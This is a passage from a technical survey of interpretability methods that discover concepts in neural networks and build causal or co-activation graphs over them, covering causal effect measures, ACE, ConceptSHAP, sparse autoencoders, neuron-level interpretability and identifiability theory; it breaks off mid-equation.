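Suppose a concept "outline" is high on 40% of images and shares no causes with the output. The network outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.9 when "outline" is high and 0.2 when it is low. Without an intervention, the probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Setting "outline" to high therefore has an effect of 0.9 − 0.48 = 0.42, and setting it to low has an effect of 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28.

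With no evidence, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the effects cancel: 0.4 × 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0. If the analyst has seen the network output "pedestrian", the probability that "outline" was high rises from 0.4 to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. The expected effect is then 0.75 × 0.42 − 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.245.

A more common measure of causal effect is the difference between the outcomes of the two interventions, which here would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) use this measure for named concepts in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. The two measures can rank concepts differently because the expected effect also depends on how common a concept is. If "outline" were high on 90% of images instead of 40%, and the network responded to it the same way, the difference would still be 0.7 but the expected effect would fall to 0.05. In this simple case, the expected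 effect equals q(1 − q)D²/P(pedestrian), where q is the share of images on which the concept is high and D is the difference, 0.7. Squaring D removes its sign, so a concept that makes "pedestrian" less likely gets a positive score too.

### Results on pedestrians and birds

Harradon and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of network and dataset: VGG19, a standard image network, on photographs of 200 bird species; its smaller relative VGG16 on the Inria pedestrian dataset; and JN6, their own six-layer network, also on Inria. They published a full list of effects only for VGG16. The table gives the strongest concept at each level, where level 0 is the shallowest, and the weakest concept on the list:

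| Concept | What it appears to show | Expected causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, feature 6 | not named | 0.175 |
| Level 3, feature 3 | a person's outline | 0.097 |
| Level 2, feature 10 | not named | 0.057 |
| Level 1, feature 3 | not named | 0.028 |
| Level 0, feature 27 | not named | 0.017 |
| Level 3, feature 28 | feet | 0.0007 |

On one photograph, the outline concept had an effect of 0.13, the largest of any concept for that image. The feet concept scored near zero, and Harradon and colleagues suggest that seeing feet may matter little to the classifier. A concept that is almost always high or almost always low will also score near zero, and they do not report how often the feet concept was active.

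The largest effect at each level is a little over half of the largest at the next level up. This may be because later concepts are closer to what classification requires. The graph could also produce this pattern, because an early concept's influence must pass through several levels of two-valued averages, and each level can lose some of it.

The names are also uncertain. To name a concept, Harradon and colleagues looked at its feature image for one photograph, found the photographs with the most similar feature images and judged by eye what they had in common. They identified a head and a body colour among the bird concepts this way. They did not check the names against labels, and they did not show or name the strongest pedestrian concept. The best-supported claim in the graph is therefore that an unidentified concept at level 4 affects the answer "pedestrian".

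The random interventions provide evidence about computation that co-activation cannot. But the published effects are calculated from the fitted Bayesian network, not measured directly from the output. The formula also requires the effect of setting a concept to high, and the experiment only ever set concepts to zero, so the model has to infer that effect from images where the concept was already high. Harradon and colleagues could have done a simple check by zeroing the outline concept on new photographs and comparing the change in the output with the model's prediction, but they report no such test. They also don't compare their method with any other, including TCAV.

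Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV against a known answer. They trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, so the true effect of colour was zero, yet TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. This supports using interventions, but it does not validate the autoencoder method, because Goyal and colleagues changed a named property in the image itself.

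*When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) came closest to a replication. Yang and colleagues reused the three losses and the effect formula with VGG19 on the bird photographs, obtained an expected effect of 0.0076 for one concept and took this as validation. Harradon and colleagues had published no effect sizes for birds, so this figure could not be compared with theirs. In a chest X-ray classifier, Yang and colleagues found effects between 0.003 and 0.014 for five concepts, again with no known answer to check them against.

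### A return to named variables

The work belonged to a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. By 2019, the team had gone back to a predefined vocabulary. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the team's project as a search for how a network represents "user-defined" concepts, which the team would then include or remove to measure their effects.

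Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, wanted variables at the level people use in explanations, such as the colour of a pedestrian's clothing. They also found that when they removed enemies from the Atari game Amidar, or moved the player, a trained agent's score collapsed and its choices followed no consistent pattern. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general rule for a causal model to describe, whatever variables it used. In a later study with the game StarCraft II, causal explanations helped people understand an AI teammate and perform better with it, but those explanations used variables that the researchers had defined.

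### Explanatory graphs

Around the same time, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) also built a graph over discovered concepts, but without a causal model, in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*. In the convolutional networks they studied, each layer applies small pattern detectors called filters at every position in a picture. One filter may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse, so they split each filter's responses into separate part patterns and made each pattern a node. An edge joins patterns in neighbouring layers that are active together and stay a stable distance apart. If an ear pattern usually lies 30 pixels above a face pattern, the face's position predicts the ear's, with a bell curve around the predicted position to allow for error.

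The algorithm works from the top layer down. For each pattern, it repeatedly adjusts the expected position and selects the 15 patterns in the layer above that best predict where the filter responds. Unlike Harradon and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues therefore select the edges from the data, although every pattern below the top layer gets 15 edges even if the relations are weak. The edges represent co-activation and geometry. Zhang and colleagues never switched off a pattern to see whether the one above it weakened, so an edge between "ear" and "face" is not evidence that the network computes one from the other.

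They tested the nodes more thoroughly than Harradon and colleagues did. If a pattern always marks the same body part, its distance from landmarks such as the head and tail should vary little between pictures. For VGG-16, this variation was 0.064 for the graph's patterns and 0.140 for whole filters. They also used the patterns to find birds' heads with three labelled examples. The normalised error was 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the best rival method and 0.092 for a version that chose its patterns with supervision. In an extended account, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) stress that the graph covers only the main part patterns and omits much of what the network encodes. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) later measured connections between concepts at different layers. They object that graphs distilled from individual filters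 miss textures and colours and lack meaningful edge weights.

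## Discovering concepts from activations (2019–2026)

Harradon and colleagues judged by eye whether their concepts were readable. Researchers have since developed simpler ways to find concepts and stricter ways to test them. Most of these methods don't draw edges between concepts, but they affect any graph built later because they determine which concepts can be active together.

### Clustering pieces of images

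TCAV needs a person to collect examples of each concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) uses a clustering algorithm to collect them instead. Its method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), starts with about 50 images of one class, such as police vans. It divides each image three separate times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture. It then resizes each piece to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activation at one layer.

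ACE then groups the pieces using k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres in activation space, assigns each piece to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its pieces. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. ACE discards pieces far from their centre and treats each remaining cluster as a concept. It then ranks the concepts by their importance to the class, using TCAV scores computed with each cluster's pieces as examples.

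Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, an image classifier. Thirty people were shown sets of six image pieces and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand, so the two kinds of concept were about equally coherent. The network's predictions also depended on ACE's concepts. Removing the five highest-scoring concepts from test images made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. For 20 classes, the network chose the right class more than 80% of the time when pieces of the top four concepts were pasted at random places on a blank image.

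Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for predicting "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. Someone listing concepts for basketball could easily have left jerseys out, which is a good argument for discovering concepts from activations.

ACE relates concepts to classes but not to one another, and its clusters would make awkward nodes for a graph. Each image piece belongs to exactly one cluster, so two concepts can be active on different pieces of an image but never on the same piece. ACE also runs on one class at a time, so police van wheels and truck wheels become separate concepts unless someone merges them.

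### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain little of what a network does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much of the network's accuracy the concepts can recover without any other information:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

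To measure accuracy from the concepts alone, they compute the strength of each concept on each part of the input, v(x), and train a small network, m, to turn these strengths back into an activation. The rest of the original network, g, then makes the prediction, g(m(v(x))). If guessing is right 10% of the time, the original network 90%, and the concepts alone 74%, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8.

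Yeh and colleagues also use this idea to discover concepts. They adjust the directions and m together so that the concept strengths predict the correct label as well as possible. Two other terms in the objective reward each direction for lying close to its nearest image patches and penalise overlap between directions. On generated data with known concepts, their method found the right concepts more often than the methods they compared it with.

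A high completeness score is weak evidence if the list of concepts is long. In a layer with 512 units, the strengths along any 512 independent directions determine the activation exactly, so even random directions could reach a completeness of 1. The 2019 version loses some of this information by discarding low strengths, but the version in the 2022 overview by Yeh and colleagues keeps them all. A complete set of concepts can also be uninterpretable, in which case Yeh and colleagues suggest that the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain to people.

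ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff: add the concepts one at a time, record how much completeness rises when a given concept joins, and average that rise over every possible order. These invented scores for two concepts show what the average conceals:

| Relation between the concepts | First alone | Second alone | Both | ConceptSHAP of each |
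|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither helps without the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two concepts have the same ConceptSHAP values in both rows, even though they are interchangeable in the top row and useful only together in the bottom row. The values rank concepts by importance but do not determine the edges of a graph.

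### Weights times a dictionary

Most discovery methods solve the same problem under different constraints, as Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show. Stack the activations of n inputs as the rows of a table A. The method looks for a dictionary D, whose rows are concept directions, and a table of weights Z, which specifies how much of each direction goes into each activation, so that

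A ≈ ZD

It chooses Z and D to minimise the total squared difference between A and ZD. The constraint determines what kind of concept comes out:

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means, as in ACE | Each activation uses one direction, with weight 1 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are perpendicular |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Every weight and every entry of D is zero or positive |
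| Archetypal analysis | Each direction is a weighted average of real activations |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | An encoder computes the weights, and only a few are non-zero |

The 2019 method of Yeh and colleagues does not quite fit, because it rebuilds the network's predictions and not its activations.

NMF suits layers whose activations are never negative. Suppose that a layer has three units and that three image patches produce the activations (2, 0, 4), (0, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Two non-negative directions rebuild all three exactly:

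(2, 0, 4) = 2 × (1, 0, 2) + 0 × (0, 1, 1)

(0, 3, 3) = 0 × (1, 0, 2) + 3 × (0, 1, 1)

(1, 2, 4) = 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, 1)

If the first patch shows a wheel and the second a window, a person might name the directions "wheel" and "window" and conclude that the third patch shows both. A typical algorithm finds such directions by starting from random non-negative numbers, then alternating between improving the weights and improving the dictionary, holding the other fixed each time. For a new patch, it keeps the dictionary fixed and finds only the weights. If the new patch's activation is (1, 1, 1), the best non-negative weights are 1/3 and 2/3. These rebuild it as (0.33, 0.67, 1.33), with a squared error of 0.67, because no combination of the two directions reproduces it exactly.

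K-means with two clusters would group the second and third patches, with a total squared error of 1.5, and miss the wheel in the third. Two perpendicular directions could rebuild all three patches exactly, but at least one would have to contain negative numbers. It would then add to some units and subtract from others, which makes it harder to interpret as part of the picture.

The example has a clear answer because one patch shows only a wheel and another only a window. Suppose instead that the data contain only two mixed patches, with activations (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 5). The "wheel" and "window" directions still rebuild both exactly, with weights (1, 2) and (2, 1). But a dictionary made of the two activations themselves also rebuilds both exactly, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two concepts in the first dictionary are always active together, while those in the second never are. A co-activation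 edge can therefore depend on which dictionary the algorithm finds.

Fel and colleagues' method CRAFT (2023) applies NMF to the activations of image patches. Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, adopted it to build a classifier and compared it with PCA and K-means. These are their figures for ResNet-50, a common image network, with photographs of ambulances and recreational vehicles before the slash and photographs of skin lesions after it. Lower is better for error and stability, higher for sparsity:

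| Method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.28 / 0.37 |
| K-means | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| NMF | 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.09 / 0.07 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that NMF has the best overall balance. Its reconstruction error is within 0.03 of PCA's on all three networks they tried, and it is much more stable. K-means does better than NMF on sparsity and stability, so the choice of NMF depends on how much one values accurate reconstruction. To choose the number of concepts, they tried every number from 6 to 16 and preferred dictionaries in which each concept's strongest patches came mostly from one class. Their discovery step therefore uses class labels but no concept labels.

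### Sparse autoencoders

Ten or twenty directions cannot separate the concepts in a layer that represents more concepts than it has units. An SAE learns many more directions, and relies on the assumption that only a few concepts are present in any one input. Its encoder computes the weights z from the activation a, and its decoder rebuilds the activation:

z = ReLU((a − b_dec) W_enc + b_enc)

â = zD + b_dec

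ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b_enc and b_dec are constants learned in training. Each feature has a column of W_enc, which determines when the feature is active, and a row of D, which determines what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. The column and the row can contain different numbers.

The original way to keep most weights at zero is to penalise their sum:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

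A larger λ leaves fewer features active, but it also shrinks the strengths of those that remain. The TopK rule avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the values (3.0, 0.4, −1.0, 2.1) become (3.0, 0, 0, 2.1). A feature that never ranks among the top k receives no training signal and becomes "dead", so developers usually add a second loss that trains inactive features.

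*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared the two rules on a toy network in which the true direction of each property is known. The network compresses 32 input properties into 8 numbers, dropping 10 and representing the other 22 well. Bal counted a property as recovered if its true direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some direction in the dictionary (1 means the directions are identical or opposite, and 0 means they are perpendicular). With about four features active per input, TopK recovered all 22 properties in each of three runs, while the penalised SAE recovered 77% on average. Bal then kept the same features active and recalculated only their strengths to minimise the error. The strengths rose by 22.5% in the penalised SAE and hardly changed in the TopK one.

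TopK can itself create dependencies between features. If the second value in the example above rose from 0.4 to 2.5, the fourth feature would drop from 2.1 to zero, even though its value before selection had not changed. Someone studying co-activation might conclude that one concept suppresses the other in the network, when the suppression occurs only in the SAE.

### Naming what the algorithm finds

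None of these methods produces names for its concepts, and people often disagree about what a concept's strongest examples have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe ACE concepts in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A reader would expect different edges for a person concept than for a face concept, since a face is part of a person.

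A language model can name the entries in a large dictionary, or a network's own units. A researcher shows it inputs that strongly activate a unit, asks for a short explanation, and tests how well the explanation predicts the unit's activation on other inputs. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts a test on GPT-2 in which GPT-4's explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. A low score can mean that the unit has no simple meaning or that the language model failed to find it.

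High scores on automatic tests of interpretability are not conclusive either, since Rocchi and colleagues point to evidence that random dictionaries can score about as well as trained ones. Discovery therefore still requires human or machine judgement, but postpones it until after training. Giving a concept the wrong name doesn't change co-activation counts or ablation results, but it does affect any edge that depends on meaning, such as "tennis is a kind of sport".

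### Comparing discovered and named concepts

Rocchi and colleagues use the shared form A ≈ ZD to compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models. They define a dictionary's concept cone as the set of activations that can be made by adding its directions with non-negative weights. The cone of (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) contains (1, 2, 4), but not (1, −1, 1), which would require subtracting "window". They describe all the methods above as having non-negative weights, although PCA's constraint allows negative ones.

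A CBM has a cone too, because each of its concept units reads the activation along a direction and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If an SAE had discovered the concepts that people named, a few of its directions should combine to give each CBM direction. Rocchi and colleagues measure this as coverage, the share of the CBM directions' squared length that such combinations rebuild. They also measure how well a linear formula predicts the CBM's concept values from the SAE's (R²), and how well the 20 most active concepts on each image agree (F1). Both of these are 1 for perfect agreement. They compared trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones, using ResNet-50:

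| Images | SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Birds | Untrained | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | Untrained | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The untrained SAEs have higher coverage, so coverage alone is not evidence that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. Rocchi and colleagues attribute the higher coverage to the geometry of random directions and advise reading the measures together. The test also compares CBM directions, which determine when a concept unit responds, with SAE directions that rebuild the activation, and these can differ even for the same concept.

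R² favors the trained SAE more clearly on ImageNet, but on the birds even the untrained one reaches 0.85. The low F1 scores suggest that the two vocabularies share information but divide it differently. One named concept may correspond to several SAE features, and one feature to a mixture of named concepts. Checking a graph of SAE features edge by edge against a graph of named concepts therefore requires first working out which groups of features correspond to which names.

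### Unstable dictionaries and inactive features

An SAE has many more directions than the NMF example, and more ways to rebuild the same data. Rocchi and colleagues warn that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting weights can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors. When they enlarged the dictionary, it predicted the CBM's concepts better, but individual features resembled those concepts less because each concept was spread across more features.

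Bal's toy experiment illustrates how large the variation can be. An SAE with 13 active features per input recovered 11% of the 22 properties on average. When Bal retrained the same configuration with stricter control over the order of calculations, it recovered 18 of the 22. With the same software version, it recovered 18 properties on Linux and 19 on Windows, because one feature lay so close to the cut-offs that rounding errors changed the result. Not every configuration was unstable. The SAE with four active features recovered all 22 properties in every run.

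Bal also tested whether recovered features affected the toy network's output. For each property, Bal presented inputs with only that property, set the best-matching feature to zero and measured the change. In the original SAE with 13 active features, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when their property was present, so removing them did nothing. Bal's abstract describes this 77% as a share of features that passed the 0.90 threshold, which overstates the result, because that SAE had recovered very few properties and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above the threshold. Most recovered features did have an effect in the other two SAEs, where 3 of 18 were inactive in the retrained version and 2 of 22 in the better SAE.

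The exceptions are a problem because they include some nearly perfect matches. The two inactive features in the better SAE had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998 with their properties. In both cases, the toy network had stored two properties as opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE had learned a single feature for the pair. The feature was active for one property, but ReLU set it to zero for the other. Forcing one of these features to a negative value still raised the missing property's output, by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Ablating the feature would therefore show no edge leading out of that property, while forcing it negative would show a strong one.

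Bal then examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by example sentences and a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matched a feature that was never active when the concept was present. A single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These numbers are too small to estimate a general rate, and the directions Bal calculated from the sentences may have been inaccurate.

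Some of the instability may come from concepts that are not single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose activations form curves or surfaces, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. An SAE can represent the circle with a few features that are all active for every day and together specify a position on it. It can also divide the circle into short stretches, with a separate feature for each. There are many ways to divide it, so two training runs can produce different features that represent the same circle equally well.

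This matters for co-activation edges. Features of one concept tend to be active together if they jointly specify a position, but to exclude one another if they cover separate stretches. Bhalla and colleagues use these positive and negative relations to group features. The groups matched the known concepts on generated data. On real language models, the researchers found that SAEs mixed the two arrangements, and they caution that features with mixed roles make grouping after training unreliable.

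### The return to single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to have no single meaning. A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that researchers had misread such evidence. He proposed that the neuron detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "Pointed" is a better name than "cat or car" because it also predicts how the neuron responds to other objects.

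Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the open language model Qwen3-32B. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main function, often with minor related ones. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that a further 7% have two related functions and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. One neuron responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which Cammarata explains as a meaning that branches out during training.

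Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with the 1.7% he could interpret in 2023. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because the models and standards differ. It is easier for a neuron to have one main meaning than to have a short explanation that predicts most of the variation in how strongly it activates. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of the example neurons still mix unrelated concepts.

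In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a language model's computation required no more neurons than SAE features. The neurons came from the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each token separately, and the researchers used them to trace causal circuits. This related result concerns how many units a graph needs, while Cammarata's estimate concerns whether people can name them.

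Neurons have practical advantages as nodes. They are part of the network, so they do not change when someone trains another dictionary, and researchers can ablate them directly, without first rebuilding the activation. Harradon and colleagues' objection, that an engineer could mix a layer's units without changing the output, applies to layers with no non-linear function between them. It is weaker for MLP neurons, because a non-linear function acts on each one separately. Other parts of a language model may need different units. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects MLPs to be fairly tractable already. For the residual stream, the running total that successive layers read from and add to, Balsam favours methods that find groups of directions.

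Even if researchers knew what each neuron represented, they would still have to find out how the neurons depend on one another. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to seize power only when a neuron for socks is also active. A researcher would have to change the two neurons separately and together to discover this, because naming each one correctly would not reveal it.

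## When concepts and their graph can be recovered (2023–2026)

A researcher can learn how two units depend on each other by changing them, but activations alone may not determine what the units are. In the wheel-and-window example, the two dictionaries fitted the same activations equally well, and a researcher could not have chosen between them by collecting more data of the same kind. Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, study which further assumptions would make that choice possible. They treat data as generated by hidden variables that may cause one another, and try to prove when an algorithm can recover those variables and their causal graph.

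Hidden variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, write P_θ for the distribution of the data under parameters θ, which may include the concept directions and the graph. Strict identifiability means that different parameters always produce different data. This is usually too much to ask, since nothing in the data fixes the order in which we number the concepts or the units in which we measure them. The practical definition therefore allows an equivalence relation, ~:

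P_θ(X) = P_θ′(X) ⟹ θ ~ θ′

Two sets of parameters that fit the data equally well may differ only in harmless ways, such as how the concepts are numbered. An edge between two concepts remains after renumbering but may be lost if the concepts are mixed together.

### Two ways for recovery to fail

Suppose that an activation is a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are concept directions. The strengths z₁ and z₂ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other strengths:

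u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For variables that are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence, so u₁ and u₂ have exactly the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. They also rebuild the same activation:

a = u₁(d₁ + d₂)/√2 + u₂(d₂ − d₁)/√2

When plotted, the pairs (z₁, z₂) form a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, but the rotation changes the graph's edges. A later concept that depends only on z₁ has one parent in the original description but two, u₁ and u₂, in the rotated one, because z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2.

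The ambiguity disappears if z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. When their signs agree, u₁ is ±√2 and u₂ is zero. When they differ, u₁ is zero and u₂ is ±√2. Knowing one rotated strength now gives information about the other, so an algorithm that searches for independent strengths will reject the rotation.

Even if we know the concepts, we may not know the arrows between them. Suppose three yes-or-no concepts form a chain, rubber → wheel → truck. "Rubber" is present in half of all images, and each later concept agrees with the one before it 80% of the time. All three are then present with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The reversed chain, truck → wheel → rubber, and the fork rubber ← wheel → truck give the same probability, and the three graphs also match on the other seven combinations of present and absent. But if we force "rubber" to be present, the first chain predicts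 "truck" in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images, while the other two graphs still predict 50%.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independencies form a Markov equivalence class. In all three graphs here, "rubber" and "truck" are related but become independent once we know whether "wheel" is present. The collider rubber → wheel ← truck belongs to a different class, because in it "rubber" and "truck" are independent until we learn about "wheel". Observation can therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs. Harradon and colleagues used layer order to determine the direction of the arrows, but this doesn't work for concepts in the same layer.

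### Recovering the concepts

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) studies when concepts can be recovered from trained image networks. It assumes that true properties z generate an image x = g(z), and that the network encodes each property along some direction, so its activations are h(x) = Dz for an invertible matrix D. A discovery method outputs a matrix M whose rows are concept directions. It succeeds if Mh(x) = PSz for every image, where S rescales the properties and P reorders them.

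PCA meets this standard if the properties are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for directions with independent strengths, allows any set of directions that D can invert. But it requires the properties to be independent, with at most one Gaussian, because the rotation above needs two Gaussian properties.

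Real properties, such as the colours of a bird's head and wings, often depend on each other. Leemann and colleagues therefore replace independence with an assumption they call disjoint mechanisms, which says that within any one image, small changes in two different properties never alter the same pixel. In the Jacobian J_g, which lists how fast each pixel changes with each property, each pixel then has a non-zero entry for at most one property. The network's output must also stay the same when the image changes in ways the properties could not produce. Under these conditions, a direction for "head colour" responds only to head pixels, while a mixture of "head colour" and "wing colour" responds to both regions. The algorithm adjusts M until different directions respond to regions that do not overlap.

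A looser assumption, independent mechanisms, requires only that the columns of J_g be perpendicular. To recover the concepts, the relative sizes of the effects must also vary between images. Otherwise, "left sky" and "right sky" would fit no better than "upper sky" and "lower sky".

Experiments show that these conditions matter. On generated images of four bars, each with its own pixels, the disjoint method scored a perfect 1.00 for matching directions to properties, and the perpendicular method scored 0.24. On images of one bar that changed colour, width and position, the disjoint method scored 0.26 and the perpendicular method scored 1.00. Scores were lower for a small classifier trained on generated shapes. ICA scored 0.65 when the properties were uncorrelated, but no method exceeded 0.44 when two properties were correlated.

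The pixel assumption can be partly tested in a trained network. If it holds, directions with non-overlapping pixels must exist, so a thorough search that finds none is evidence against it. Finding some would not confirm it, because the assumption also concerns how the images were generated. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical settings do not strictly satisfy it. Their theorem recovers the graph's nodes, whatever the dependencies between them, but not its edges.

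Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use class labels instead of pixels. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "ocean" and "shell". Their main condition, structural diversity, requires that each concept have a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and the others together have every other concept.

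"Shell" satisfies the condition because sharks lack only that concept, but "predator" does not because turtles lack both "predator" and "sleek body". A weaker theorem still separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but not from each other. Adding a third class with every concept except "predator" would make "predator" satisfy the condition. Comparing dog breeds does not help if the only concepts are "barks" and "furry" and every breed has both.

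Under structural diversity and some technical conditions, the theorem guarantees recovery of each concept that varies between classes, up to order and a reversible change of scale. It also guarantees recovery of the table C, which records the links between classes and concepts. C contains none of the four kinds of edge between two concepts, and the theory excludes direct edges by assuming that concepts are independent within a class. For example, "wings" and "feathers" go together because birds have both, but among birds neither predicts the other. Researchers can check the independence assumption after training by looking for concepts that vary together within one class. Structural diversity is harder to check because C is unknown.

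Zheng and colleagues recovered concepts more accurately on synthetic data that met the conditions than on data that did not. They also found concepts such as heel height and ankle width in photographs of ankle boots, but had no true values to compare them with.

### Recovering a graph behind the data

A hidden concept may explain why other concepts go together, as a dog's breed explains the relation between its eyes and nose. In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) give conditions for recovering hierarchies of such concepts. They write an image as x = g(d, c), where d contains discrete concepts, such as eye shape, and c contains continuous ones, such as lighting. The function g must be reversible, so that the image preserves all this information, and for any fixed d it must be continuous in both directions. Each combination of discrete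 concepts then produces its own continuous surface of images, and these surfaces never meet. To separate the concepts within d, the theorem also assumes that, for any two of them, each affects some part of the image that the other does not.

The next step finds the hidden parents by counting states. Suppose that a yes-or-no "breed" concept is the only link between eyes and nose. Their joint probabilities are then a sum of two tables, one for each breed, and within each table eyes and nose are independent:

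P(eyes, nose) = Σ_k P(breed = k) P(eyes | k) P(nose | k)

The non-negative rank is the smallest number of such tables that can reproduce the joint probabilities. Kong and colleagues prove that it equals the number of states in the smallest set of concepts that separates the two groups. Comparing many groups in this way reveals the structure, provided that each hidden concept has enough children and neighbours and that no hidden concept is one of three concepts that are all joined to one another. Faithfulness in the causal-graph sense must also hold, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not coincidence.

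Even then, the theorem guarantees recovery of the graph only up to Markov equivalence, which leaves the direction of some arrows undecided, and only after merging some redundant hidden concepts. The graph's edges are causal claims about how the data arose, the fourth of the four meanings. On nine synthetic graphs, the method scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on F1, a measure of agreement with the true edges. An earlier method that did not allow for higher-level concepts scored at most 0.69. The conditions on children and neighbours concern the hidden graph, so nobody can check them directly before recovering it.

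Kong and colleagues also drew a small graph for an image generator. When they changed how a prompt described a dog, the eyes changed but the tree's branches did not, which is evidence that the generator makes the eyes depend on the dog. However, the researchers chose the words that served as concepts, and they caution that their theorem does not directly give guarantees for such generators.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, work with language model activations. For the token at position t, their model is

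h_t = Gz_t

z_t = Σ_τ B_τ z_{t−τ} + Nz_t + ε_t

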